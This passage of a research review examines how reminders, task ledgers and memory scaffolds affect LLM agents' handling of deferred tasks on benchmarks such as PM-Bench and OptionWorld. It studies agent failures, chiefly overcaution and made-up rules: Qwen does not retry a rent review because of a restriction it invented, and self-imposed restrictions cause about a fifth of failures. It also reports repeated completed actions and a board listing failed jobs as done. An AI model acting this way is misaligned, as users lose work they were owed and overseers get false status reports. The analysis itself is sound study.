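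They tested Qwen3-8B on 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. These are averages per run:

| Version | Accuracy | Input tokens | Model calls | Notes saved or edited | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory tools | 19.4% | 1,078,000 | 45.3 | – | – |
| Memory tools, no training | 20.4% | 314,000 | 21.8 | 20.6 | 4.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 41.6% | 153,000 | 15.9 | 3.9 | 0.21 |
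| After reinforcement learning | 42.8% | 136,000 | 15.2 | 4.1 | 0.21 |

Before any training, the tools cut input tokens by about 70% but barely changed accuracy. Accuracy doubled only after fine-tuning. It's hard to know how much of that gain came from the notes, because there is no version of Qwen3-8B that had the same amount of training without the memory tools. Practice at web research could account for a lot of it.

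Results for untrained models are more informative because the only difference is whether the agent has the tools. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 60.2% to 65.0% on GAIA, or about five more questions. On 150 questions from BrowseComp, a harder test of web research, it improved from 22.7% to 30.7%. QwQ-32B gained 5.8 points on GAIA, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.9 because it often couldn't produce valid calls when it had four tools instead of two. Having to operate a ledger can apparently make a weak model do worse.

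One of the BrowseComp questions shows how notes can help. Claude had to identify a company, then the city it was based in, then a band from that city, and so on. Without the memory tools, Claude settled on the wrong company on its fifth turn, spent more than thirty turns on searches that depended on the mistake, and gave up. With the tools, it recorded each link in the chain after confirming it and reached the right answer.

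After training, Qwen3-8B cleared its conversation only about once every five runs, so most runs used only the notes. Failed runs had about twice as many of these resets as successful ones, probably because a struggling agent builds up more clutter, though the comparison can't rule out that the resets did some harm.

Zhu and colleagues also altered the notes by hand to see whether the agent would notice, which comes close to testing stale items directly. When they changed the plan just after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the altered plan. When they changed a fact later in the run, the agent often caught the error because the search results behind the fact were still in the conversation. The agent never recovered when they changed a fact it had saved before a reset. They give no counts, but this pattern makes sense because a reset removes the evidence that could have exposed the error.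 They suggest storing a link to the evidence with each fact so that the agent can recheck it.

CORAL and Uni-LaViRA both give the agent one overall task per run, and their lists break that task into parts. They are evidence that an agent can use a list to keep its place within a task, but they don't test whether it would return to a separate task, such as the toner, after an hour of working on receipts.

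### Where the reminder goes

A to-do list stays where the agent last wrote it in the conversation, so by the 31st receipt, dozens of tool calls and results may follow it. Tzolov attributes skipped steps to models overlooking tasks buried in a long context. Ding and colleagues have the model restate the list at every step so that the unfinished items are always in the most recent text. CORAL's reset keeps the list close to the next action by removing nearly everything that could come between them.

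The reasoning is sensible, but neither experiment tests it, because both compare having a list with not having one and don't vary where the list appears in the prompt. A recent reminder also isn't always enough. The model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned to restate its task still put the phone in the wrong place.

### What a reminder costs

A short reminder adds few tokens, but the model processes it again on every later call. Suppose the scaffold adds a 100-token reminder before every fifth call in a session of 65 calls, about as many as Claude Opus 5 made in Chang and colleagues' uninterrupted sessions. The model would process the first reminder in 61 calls, the second in 56, and so on down to 1 for the last. Over the session, that adds up to 403 times, or 40,300 tokens. Opus used about 3.1 million tokens in such a session, so the reminders would add a little over 1%.

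A reminder before every call would add 214,500 tokens, or about 7%. If the scaffold deleted the old copy each time, the reminders would add only 6,500. But deleting earlier text can lose the discount that providers often give when a prompt begins with the same text as the previous one.

Keeping the ledger up to date can take more work than reading it. Before training, Qwen3-8B made an average of 20.6 changes to its notes in 21.8 calls, and Zhu and colleagues found that it was mostly rewriting the same entry. After training, it made about four changes per run.

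It is harder to measure how much of the model's attention the reminders take up. Anthropic evidently thinks this matters, because Claude Code now leaves out the to-do and Task tools by default on models newer than Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says that newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written checklist, and that the tools' definitions and reminders take up context. It doesn't publish measurements to support this, and keeping track of the steps in one job may be easier than keeping track of several unrelated jobs. Anthropic still provides the tools on every model in background and cloud sessions.

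## Do more reminders get more tasks done on time?

Claude Code's reminders came every five turns, whether or not anything was due. Liu and Gabriel tested similar fixed schedules in PM-Bench, their simulated week of deferred tasks, and compared them with a task ledger and with no aid.

### A week of deferred tasks

Each of the 80 steps gives the agent a short scene, a choice of three everyday activities and a menu of further actions. In one step, the agent is making breakfast and can pour coffee, open a note or check the window. The menu includes taking an antibiotic at breakfast, finishing an intake form and cleaning a mug. Only the antibiotic is due, and the other menu items are tasks for later or decoys.

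There are 81 scored tasks and 74 decoys. Many tasks, like the antibiotic one, have a cue in the scene. For others, the agent has to check for the cue, either on the clock or in one of ten other channels, such as email or an appointment portal. Seven tasks come up on one day and are due on a later one. There are also eleven changes of plan, including six reschedulings and two cancellations. For example, the agent may first be told to pick up a replacement filter when a hardware counter clears, and later be told to wait for a text message instead. Acting when the counter clears would then count as a false alarm.

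Before using the week, Liu and Gabriel confirmed by simulation that an agent could do every task on time if it checked every necessary channel, so the missed tasks were the agents' own failures.

The menu in PM-Bench lists pending tasks at every step, so the agent only has to recognise that a task is due, not recall it. In the errands example, no menu would keep listing the toner, so a ledger may add less in PM-Bench than it would in an office. The instructions also allow the agent to act when it is unsure, which could well encourage false alarms in every setup.

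### Scoring hits, misses and false alarms

An agent could catch every due task by choosing everything on the menu, or avoid all false alarms by never acting. Liu and Gabriel's main measure, Set-F1, penalises both:

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due tasks the agent chose at the right step, FP is the number of actions it chose that weren't due, and FN is the number of due tasks it didn't choose.

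Suppose three tasks are due: sending a budget note, responding to a moved call and checking in with a manager. An agent that does only the first two has TP = 2, FP = 0 and FN = 1, so it scores 4 / (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8. If it sends only the budget note and takes one irrelevant action, it scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. The instructions allow up to eight actions per step, and an agent that did all three due tasks plus five irrelevant actions would score 6 / (6 + 5 + 0), or about 0.55.

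The benchmark totals the three counts over the whole week, then applies the formula and reports the score as a percentage. A late action counts as two errors, a miss at the step when it was due and a false alarm at the step when the agent took it.

### What the ledger and the heartbeats did

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Llama 3.3 70B, two Mistral models and three sizes of Qwen3. In the ledger setup, the agent rewrites a list of at most five pending items at every step. A heartbeat is a periodic prompt to check the channels. In one setup, the agent can turn the heartbeat on or off and set its interval to 30 or 60 minutes. In two others, the heartbeat runs automatically, every 60 or 30 minutes of simulated time.

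The table combines the results of all eight models, which had 648 tasks in total. The on-time counts are calculated from the paper's pooled scores and false-alarm totals.

| Setup | Average Set-F1 | Tasks done on time | False alarms | Channel checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0 | 358 | 199 | 106 |
| Task ledger | 62.8 | 358 | 134 | 118 |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1 | 398 | 178 | 130 |
| Hourly heartbeat | 56.6 | 378 | 422 | 172 |
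| Half-hourly heartbeat | 57.8 | 394 | 489 | 203 |

More reminders got only a few more tasks done on time. With half-hourly heartbeats, the agents did 36 more tasks on time than with no aid, but they also raised 290 more false alarms, about eight for each extra task. The ledger did not change the number of tasks done on time. Its higher score came entirely from a one-third cut in false alarms, so it seems to have made the agents more selective but no better at remembering tasks.

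The ledger's design may have made it less useful. Agents had to record each task by its menu number, and the numbers changed every day. An entry saved as "task_7" on Monday could refer to a different task on Tuesday unless the agent's short note made clear which task it meant. Agents with the ledger did 21 of the 56 tasks that carried over to a later day, compared with 25 for agents with no aid, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

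Breaking the on-time results down by cue shows where the heartbeats helped:

| Setup | Cue in the scene | Cue on the clock | Cue in another channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 79% | 46% | 3% |
| Task ledger | 80% | 45% | 2% |
| Optional heartbeat | 84% | 55% | 10% |
| Hourly heartbeat | 77% | 55% | 11% |
| Half-hourly heartbeat | 77% | 60% | 16% |

The heartbeats helped agents with tasks that required checking something, but agents prompted every half hour still missed about five in six of the tasks that depended on a channel other than the clock.

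A check also doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on everything it finds. In one run with half-hourly heartbeats, Qwen3-32B had to take a routine dose of medication at 11:00 and do a one-off task that the user had moved to the same time. It checked the clock and took the medication but didn't do the one-off task.

These heartbeats can name channels worth checking, but they don't include the channels' contents or mention any task. Liu and Gabriel's software has another version that does remind the agent of its tasks, but the reported runs appear not to have used it. The results are therefore evidence about prompting an agent to look for news at fixed times, not about regularly showing it the ledger, as Claude Code did.

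It's unclear why the automatic heartbeats caused so many false alarms. The half-hourly version led to only 97 more checks than no aid, or about 12 per model over the week, which seems too few to account for 290 more false alarms. Perhaps a prompt to check also makes a model more inclined to act, whatever it finds.

Checking much more often didn't solve the problem. In another setup, three helper agents watched for events, news and changes of plan, and a coordinator chose the actions. This system made 1,661 checks and completed 274 tasks on time, but its average score was only 45.2. Liu and Gabriel replayed the same runs with the helpers voting on each action. A majority vote caught more tasks than the coordinator but raised 655 false alarms, and the average score fell to 37.2. With a unanimous vote, the average was 35.3. The coordinator had plenty of information, so the hard part was apparently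 deciding what to do with it.

### How firm is the ranking?

The paper's abstract credits the 65.1 to an agent using GPT-5.4, but that figure is the average over all eight models. GPT-5.4 itself scored 79.1 with the optional heartbeat. These are the scores for each model:

| Model | No aid | Ledger | Optional heartbeat | Hourly | Half-hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 79.1 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
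| GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.9 | 74.8 | 76.6 | 74.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.4 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Mistral Large | 75.3 | 66.7 | 73.7 | 69.3 | 74.7 |
| Mistral Small | 52.6 | 63.4 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.4 | 51.7 | 48.5 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.1 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 71.9 | 42.5 | 39.8 |

The optional heartbeat's lead depends on Qwen3-8B, whose score rises from 42.0 to 71.9. That would put the smallest Qwen model more than 20 points ahead of the two larger ones in the same setup, and automatic heartbeats gave it no similar gain. Without Qwen3-8B, the ledger has the highest average, at 65.0, followed by the optional heartbeat at 64.1 and no aid at 62.6.

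Liu and Gabriel ran each model once per setup, always on the same week, so their results can't show whether the jump would happen again. Zhao and Wu (2026) ran a separate test in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, where Qwen3-8B scored 39.8 with no aid. That is close to the original 42.0, so the 71.9 is probably the odd result.

There are other reasons to suspect that the optional heartbeat's gain was due to chance. About 16 of its 40 extra on-time tasks had their cue in the scene, where it isn't obvious how a prompt to check the channels would help. Agents with the optional heartbeat also made only 24 more checks over the week than agents with no aid, or three per model. Liu and Gabriel don't report how often the agents switched the heartbeat on.

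The evidence against automatic heartbeats also depends heavily on one model. Without Qwen3-14B, the half-hourly version is only 0.7 points behind no aid. A few models also seem to have produced a very large number of the false alarms. With half-hourly heartbeats, precision (the share of an agent's chosen actions that were due) averages 63% across the eight models, but it is only about 45% when all their actions are pooled.

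The ledger raised the scores of six models, most of all Mistral Small, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B, but it lowered Mistral Large's score by 8.6 points and GPT-5.3-Codex's by 4.1. Liu and Gabriel suggest this is because models start with different weaknesses. For example, a heartbeat may help a cautious model that rarely checks for news but push another into acting too often.

That's plausible, but chance could produce a similar pattern. Mistral Large and GPT-5.3-Codex had the two highest scores with no aid, and both did worse with every aid. If those unaided runs were lucky, almost any second run would have looked like a decline. One more task done on time raises a model's score by about a point, so a difference of two or three points between setups is only about two or three tasks.

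Other studies support the view that prompting models to act leads to unwanted actions as well as wanted ones. *Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that watch live video and speak up when the user needs help. Reminding them of their task raised the share of necessary interventions they made by up to 17 percentage points, but it also added about 4.6 unwanted responses for every minute they should have been silent. Some models act too often even without reminders. In *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting gave a needed warning 98% of the time, but stayed silent only 44% of the time when the danger had passed.

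### A reminder at the end of the prompt

Reminders worked much better on a simpler task. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether models still follow a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters, when they also have other work to do. Ordinary code, rather than a model, checked the responses.

The ordinary prompt contains a writing task with a formatting rule, followed by extra work such as a trivia question or maths problems. The reminder version puts the rule first, under a heading in capitals, and ends with a sentence telling the model to remember its formatting instructions. The table shows how often the models followed the rule.

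| Model | Writing task alone | With five maths problems | Five maths problems, reminder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86.1% | 66.7% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.3% | 72.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.9% | 70.4% | 98.1% |

The improvement is large, but the reminder version also leaves out the original writing task, so the reminder is not the only change. In one ordinary prompt, o4-mini had to write a rap that finished with "Peace!", add nothing after it, and also summarise a news article. It ended the rap correctly, then broke the rule by adding the summary. The reminder version of such a prompt would contain only the rule and the article, so the model would have one natural place to stop. With a single maths problem, responses in the reminder version were about half as long as in the ordinary one, which probably made some of the other rules easier to follow too.

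A second experiment by Mittal isolates the reminder's effect better. Its prompts combined one to five formatting rules with up to three maths problems, and the only difference between the two conditions was whether the prompt ended with the reminder sentence. On average, the reminder raised the share of responses that followed every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect ranged from a gain of about 25 points to a loss of 30 across combinations, but each combination had only ten prompts with the reminder and ten without. A single general reminder apparently helps little when there are several things to remember.

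Even the small gain may not carry over to long tasks. Mittal's reminder comes right before the response that has to follow the rule, whereas an agent might take hundreds of actions between a reminder and when a task is due. Mittal's rules also always apply and never change, so a model can't follow one too early or after the user has cancelled it. The experiment therefore couldn't measure false alarms, which were the main drawback of heartbeats in PM-Bench.

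### Tracking what is due

If the difficulty is deciding when to act, a scaffold could help more by tracking which tasks are due than by sending more reminders. Zhao and Wu built such a scaffold, the Prospective Intention Store, which keeps a ledger of each task's trigger, action and status. At every step, the model extracts new tasks and changes of plan from the text, and ordinary code updates the ledger and filters out tasks that can't be due yet. The agent then checks the channels that the remaining tasks depend on.

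On the PM-Bench week, the system raised DeepSeek-Chat's Set-F1 from 67.7 to 82.9. Two smaller models also improved, Qwen3.5-4B from 57.4 to 70.1 and the even smaller Gemma-E2B from 4.2 to 66.2. Without the system, DeepSeek-Chat missed four of the seven tasks that carried over to a later day, and with it, none. DeepSeek-Chat's false alarms rose only from 5 to 7, but Qwen3.5-4B's more than doubled, from 15 to 31. DeepSeek-Chat also took 16.4 minutes to complete the week instead of 1.3, and used at least two and a half times as many input tokens.

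PRO-MEMORY, the system that Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, relies more on the model's judgement. Suppose a user asks an agent to share some slides once they have been approved. PRO-MEMORY handles the request in four phases:

1. *Formation.* The model records the goal (share the slides), the condition (approval) and whether the task is one-off or recurring. It also stores a link to the message that the goal came from.
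2. *Maintenance.* The goal stays pending even if nobody mentions it again. If the user later changes the plan, the system links the new message to the goal and leaves the original record as it was.
3. *Cue-guided initiation.* When something relevant happens, the model rereads the linked messages and compares them with the new event. A discussion of revisions to the slides is relevant but isn't approval, so the model should wait. When the approval arrives, it should act. It can also check a channel for a missing fact, or conclude that the goal is already met or no longer wanted.
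4. *Selective enactment.* The system combines the action with whatever the agent was going to do anyway, and a final review can hold back actions that the evidence doesn't support. Once the agent has taken the action for a one-off task, the system retires the goal so that it can't trigger the action again.

The third phase separates remembering a task from judging that it is due. In one PM-Bench example, the agent has to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two ordinary memory systems retrieved the request when something related came up and proposed the call too early. After the user cancelled the call, one of these systems proposed it again. PRO-MEMORY waited, dropped the goal after the cancellation, and did not propose the call at the original time.

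Bei and colleagues compared PRO-MEMORY with six other memory systems on five models. In the strongest of the six, from *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second agent watches the first and decides whether to remind it of something specific, such as a requirement it is about to violate. Each cell in the table gives the Set-F1 on PM-Bench, followed by the number of false alarms in the week.

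| Model | No memory | Selective reminders | PRO-MEMORY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2, 18 | 72.7, 7 | 76.0, 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6, 46 | 64.8, 13 | 73.2, 6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.8, 19 | 69.1, 7 | 70.1, 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.8, 23 | 68.5, 13 | 76.2, 8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.2, 18 | 72.2, 3 | 70.7, 4 |

With PRO-MEMORY, all five models did more tasks on time and raised fewer false alarms than with no memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 35 tasks on time to 57, while its false alarms fell from 18 to 8. The selective reminders had much the same effect, so agents can do more tasks on time without acting at the wrong time more often.

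The content of reminders may matter more than their frequency. Wu and colleagues had one agent work on a set of customer-service tasks while a second agent wrote it reminders. The first agent solved 55.0% of the tasks with no reminders, 61.2% when the second agent could stay silent, and 61.5% when the second agent had to write a reminder at every step.

PRO-MEMORY's lead over the selective reminders is less certain than its lead over no memory. For the two Claude models, the PM-Bench scores in the table include an optional feature that learns from the benchmark's feedback after each simulated day, which the competing systems didn't receive. In repeated runs on three models, PRO-MEMORY beat the strongest competitor by an average of 3.9 points with this feature and 1.9 without it. Zhao and Wu's system and PRO-MEMORY also appeared after PM-Bench was released and were tested on the same single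 week, so their designs may suit that week better than others.

Bei and colleagues also removed parts of PRO-MEMORY to see which ones mattered. Discarding all pending goals whenever a new event arrived lowered both Claude models' scores by only about two points each, perhaps because the menu still listed the tasks. Giving Claude Haiku 4.5 the most recent messages instead of the ones linked to each goal lowered its score by 8.5 points and more than doubled its false alarms. Keeping one-off goals active after the agent had acted on them also increased false alarms on both models. At least in this test, keeping a list of goals seems to have mattered less than having the right evidence for each one.

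Unnecessary interventions remained common when there was no list of possible actions. In a second benchmark, ProactiveBench, the agent watches someone write or program and decides whether to offer help, and another model judges whether the user would accept. PRO-MEMORY had the highest F1 score with all five models, but the judge still rejected between 32% and 44% of its offers. With GLM-4.7, PRO-MEMORY and the selective reminders both scored 69.6 to one decimal place, but the judge rejected 44% of PRO-MEMORY's offers and 32% of those made with selective reminders. PRO-MEMORY missed far fewer chances to help, so which one a user would prefer depends on how much unwanted interruptions bother them.

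## Does a reminded agent finish the work?

In PM-Bench, an agent completes a task by picking it from a menu at the right step. Most errands take more work than that. For example, if a supplier sends back a toner order because it lacks a cost code, the agent has to find the code, resubmit the order and check that it went through. A reminder could get an agent to start an errand like this, but the agent might still not finish it.

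### Sixty days of loose ends

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OptionWorld*, tested agents as long-term personal assistants. (This is a different team from the one that made TimeArena.) They wrote eight simulated lives, including those of a retired tenant, a freelance contractor and a caregiver going back to work. Each life lasts 60 days and contains 24 matters to discover and resolve, 192 in all. For example, an insurer might list a premium as unpaid even though the bank has a receipt for it. The agent gets a general instruction to look after the person's affairs but no list of these matters, so it has to spot them in each day's events and records.

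Five of the six systems ran in the same scaffold, which starts a new conversation every simulated day. The scaffold carries over the agent's saved notes, the feedback on its actions, and its "watchpoints" (conditions the agent has decided to look out for). The agent therefore starts each day with its own list of unfinished business, which amounts to a daily reminder. It can contact only one outside party a day and inspect only 46 of the roughly 70 records in each life.

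Zhang and colleagues score every matter at six stages. In one of DeepSeek's successes, a contractor's receipt was for a commercial software plan, but the software showed a personal plan. The agent had from day 8 to day 16 to act.

1. *Source found.* The agent opened the receipt on day 7.
2. *Problem identified.* On day 8 it recognised that the two plans didn't match.
3. *Judgment supported.* It had read both records by then, so it wasn't guessing.
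4. *Judgment in time.* Day 8 was within the period for acting.
5. *Action delivered.* It asked the licensing desk to reconcile the records, and the simulator accepted the request.
6. *Outcome confirmed.* On day 9 the desk returned the request because it needed a case reference. The agent added one and resubmitted on day 10, and on day 11 the desk confirmed that it had resolved the issue.

Only the last stage counts as success. An agent can also reach it by preserving an option the user would otherwise lose, such as a clinic pickup, even if the underlying problem is still unsolved. Two language models judged each log without knowing which system produced it, software checked the dates and receipts, and people reviewed every run.

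Each system lived through all eight lives three times. The table gives the share of matters that reached each stage.

| System | Source found | Problem identified | Judgment supported | In time | Action delivered | Outcome confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro, Codex | 85.1% | 80.7% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.5% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
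| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.9% | 60.2% | 55.0% | 54.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 81.4% | 63.0% | 54.7% | 54.3% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

Even the best system, GPT-6 Astra Pro, left more than a third of the matters unresolved. It was the only one run in Codex, so its lead could come partly from the scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a family known for open weights, beat three closed models, although its success rate ranged from 33.3% to 56.8% across runs.

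The systems fell short at different stages. Gemini usually opened a relevant source but often didn't identify the problem in it. Grok made 289 well-supported judgments in time but didn't follow 128 of them with a suitable action. DeepSeek and GPT-6 Astra were about equally good at reaching a timely judgment, but on 275 matters where both clearly reached one, GPT-6 Astra resolved 262 and DeepSeek resolved 207.

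### Having the facts and not acting

Across all six systems there were 2,096 failures. In 1,038 of them (49.5%), the agent had obtained all the key facts before the deadline.

The agent could still have lost the key facts afterwards, so Zhang and colleagues searched the text the models had read, which they had saved for two of the three runs. For the five systems in the shared scaffold, the key facts were still in the last input before the deadline in 460 of 1,295 failures (35.5%). In those cases, a reminder repeating the facts would have given the agent no new information.

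DeepSeek accounts for much of that figure. It had the facts in 158 of its 211 failures, or 75%, compared with 28% for the other four systems combined. It collected more facts than the others, so fewer of its failures came from missing facts.

Some of the remaining failures came from missing information rather than forgetting. Every run in the shared scaffold had used up its 46 inspections by day 39. On matters that came up after day 40, the four systems other than DeepSeek lacked the facts in 97% of their failures. They could still have obtained some of those facts by comparing two records, which can reveal the records' contents without using up an inspection. In a sample of 80 failures, the agent lacked the key facts in 35, and the researchers showed that a comparison would have retrieved them in 15 of those.

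An agent can also have the facts in its context without drawing the right conclusion from them. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark of long-running decisions, distinguishes agents that never infer the problem from agents that infer it but don't act. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found evidence of the second failure in simple grid worlds. They estimated the agents' beliefs, partly from the models' internal representations, and found that these estimates were often more reliable than the agents' behaviour.

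To see what went wrong in OptionWorld, Zhang and colleagues had language models classify the failures and people check every label. They left out 160 that normal limits alone could explain, such as quotas. Of the other 1,936:

- 30.2% came from information that the agent didn't obtain, combine or retain in time
- 21.3% came from not taking an available action, or not changing one that wasn't working
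- 18.9% came from a restriction that the agent had added itself
- 6.4% came from a wrong or outdated view of the situation
- 2.0% came from mistakes in carrying out an action
- 21.3% were unclear

The mix of failures varied a lot between models, so a single style of reminder is unlikely to suit them all. Problems with choosing or adjusting actions made up 47.7% of Grok's failures. Self-imposed restrictions made up 29.8% of Qwen's failures but only 2.4% of GPT-6 Astra's.

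Agents sometimes recorded a problem but didn't fix it. In the life of a food-business owner, a supplier had issued a credit, but a payment for the full amount was still scheduled. On day 24 Grok saved a note, set a watchpoint and filed a risk report, but did nothing else. DeepSeek asked the user for approval the same day and changed the payment on day 27, five days before the deadline. Qwen made 12,553 tool calls over its 24 runs and Claude Fable 5.1 made 8,049, yet Qwen resolved two fewer matters. About 44% of Qwen's extra calls were risk reports and watchpoints.

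### Invented reasons to wait

A saved note can even stop an agent from acting. In one run, Qwen was handling a rent review for the retired tenant, with a deadline on day 26. On day 19, the simulator rejected its request with a message that the procedure didn't match the evidence. Qwen guessed that a companion record was missing and saved a note to "retry after a companion entry". On day 24, it noted that it had not retried because no such entry had arrived.

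Nothing in the rejection required another record. Qwen hadn't forgotten the matter or the deadline, which it mentioned in the same sentence as its decision not to retry. It had even planned to retry on day 24, but only if the record turned up. On another matter in the same run, it correctly waited for a daily quota to reset and tried again the next day. It could evidently wait and retry, but here it treated its own guess that it needed another record as a real rule.

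Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, explain why such a mistake tends to last. If an agent stores "API X failed" after a few timeouts, it stops trying the service and so never sees the evidence that it works again. They suggest storing several possible explanations, each with a probability. When a new observation supports an explanation, its probability rises from *p* to

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

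where *d* is the strength of the evidence and 0.99 is the maximum. An explanation at 0.5 that receives support of strength 0.4 goes up to 0.7. Qwen might then have kept "a record is missing" alongside "I cited the wrong evidence" and tested the second. Liao and colleagues' system had the best average results in tests of conversational memory and simulated housework, but those tests don't show whether it would cut needless waiting.

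There is some causal evidence that agents' own false notes hurt their performance. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent that built towers in a simulated world had written in its memory file that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this, its towers got significantly taller.

A reason to wait can also become outdated. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six notes from earlier work and let them check the sources of two. One note warned against repeating a discount that had lost customers, but a later record had withdrawn the warning. In the main experiment, six models followed the outdated warning in 116 of 150 trials. They rarely checked its source, which would have shown that it no longer applied. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks on that source,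 decisions that fitted the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

### Doing finished work again

OptionWorld agents also repeated steps they had already completed. In the shared scaffold, this happened on 69 matters and led to 106 rejected actions. Gemini was responsible for 59 of the 69. In one run, it carried out an operation on day 6, received confirmation on day 7, and then tried to reuse the same approval on days 7, 9 and 13.

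The simulator blocked these repeats, so 40 of the 69 matters still counted as successes. A real toner supplier might send more cartridges instead of blocking a repeat order. A completion score can therefore miss this kind of false alarm, which a reminder about finished work could encourage.

Scaffolds can make the opposite mistake and mark unfinished work as done. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a shared task board on which agents hand jobs to one another. Of 16 jobs in one deployment, three ended in errors, but the board listed all three as done because the software sets that status whenever the worker stops, whatever the reason. A reminder that relied on this board would omit those jobs.

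### Three attempts to help

Zhang and colleagues then returned to selected points in the simulations and tried supplying missing facts, reminding the agent to review its work, and correcting a false note.

To test the effect of supplying missing facts, the researchers restarted Gemini at three points before it failed. In one, a contractor's buyout offer covered one advertising campaign, but a ledger listed three renewals. The other two, from separate runs, concerned a worker whose college credited 400 training hours, while the certification rules allowed 720 with a supervisor's proof. The researchers ran one comparison for the agent and gave it a table of the result, without explaining the discrepancy or proposing an action. Another version swapped that table's rows and columns. Each cell in the results table shows how many of three continuations succeeded.

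| Restart point | No help | Facts added | Same facts, table turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyout | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Training hours, run 2 | 0 (1 unclear) | 0 (2 unclear) | 0 (3 unclear) |
| Training hours, run 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 (1 unclear) |

At two of the three points, successes rose from 0/3 without the facts to 3/3 with them, which is stronger evidence than the small sample might suggest. If the facts made no difference and three of the six continuations at a point were going to succeed anyway, all three would land in the group with the facts only one time in 20. But the researchers chose cases where they knew a comparison would fill the gap, and they also chose which records to compare. The result shows that missing facts contributed to these agents' failures, but not how many failures in general would be fixed by supplying them.

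The reminders were for agents that already had the facts. Gemini had to deal with an inspection that overlapped with a pickup, and DeepSeek with a family car that two people needed at once. Both agents understood the problem, had a permitted next step, and had enough time. Of the 12 failures screened for these conditions, only these two clearly met all three.

A general reminder asked the agent to consider its unresolved matters and choose a next step. A more specific one told it to check whether "permitted follow-up, retry after a lifted restriction, or another lawful approach" was appropriate. Neither reminder said what the unresolved matter was. Each cell again covers three continuations.

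| Case | Acted in time, general | Acted in time, specific | Succeeded, general | Succeeded, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and pickup (Gemini) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Family car (DeepSeek) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These counts are too small to show that the specific reminder works better. If one of the six continuations in each case would have acted regardless of the reminder, both would be in the specific-reminder group by chance a quarter of the time.

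The timing gives further reason to doubt that the reminders led the agents to act. Each reminder appeared once, and the conversation started afresh the next day. Gemini got its reminder on day 15 and acted on day 22, while DeepSeek got its on day 16 and acted on day 19. By then the reminders were no longer in context, so they could have had an effect only through what the agents did or saved in the meantime.

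Gemini's run shows how an agent can resume a task and still fail. Gemini asked about the overlap on day 22, the last day that counted, but did not carry out the user-approved solution until day 27.

The false-note experiment was much larger. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max, a different model from the Qwen in the main test, a note that wrongly banned it from contacting anyone. Under the real rules, it could ask questions but not make commitments. They left the note alone, reworded it without changing its meaning, or corrected it, and ran each version ten times at each of six points. They also tried putting the note before the records and announcing in a later message that a required wait was over. The table shows how often the model made a permitted inquiry.

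| Presentation | False note kept | False note reworded | Note corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note after the records | 5/60 | 8/60 | 60/60 |
| Note before the records, wait declared over | 51/60 | 49/60 | 60/60 |

The difference between 60 and 5 is too large to be due to chance. In 360 further trials where the rules actually banned contact, the model never tried to contact anyone, so it hadn't simply become more willing to contact people.

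The experiment is still narrow. The researchers wrote the false note, whereas Qwen had invented its own in the rent review. The corrected note also stated explicitly that the model could ask questions. Each trial ended after the model had a chance to ask, so none shows whether the matter would have been resolved.

In larger tests, reminders have modestly increased the share of whole tasks that agents complete. With Wu and colleagues' system of selective reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.9% of 85 command-line tasks, up from 37.6% without reminders. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 43.5% to 45.9%, a gain of two tasks.

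### What to put in a reminder

A reminder should name the next permitted step. OptionWorld agents reliably followed up when feedback specified what to correct. In the shared scaffold, 99 requests came back for correction and 126 got a partial answer with enough time left to respond. The agents followed up on all of them, resolving 91 of the returned requests and 109 of the partially answered ones. These may have been easier matters, since the agents had already got as far as sending a request. Even so, this contrasts with the overlapping appointments, where Gemini found its contact unavailable on day 10 and didn't try again when the contact was available on day 15.

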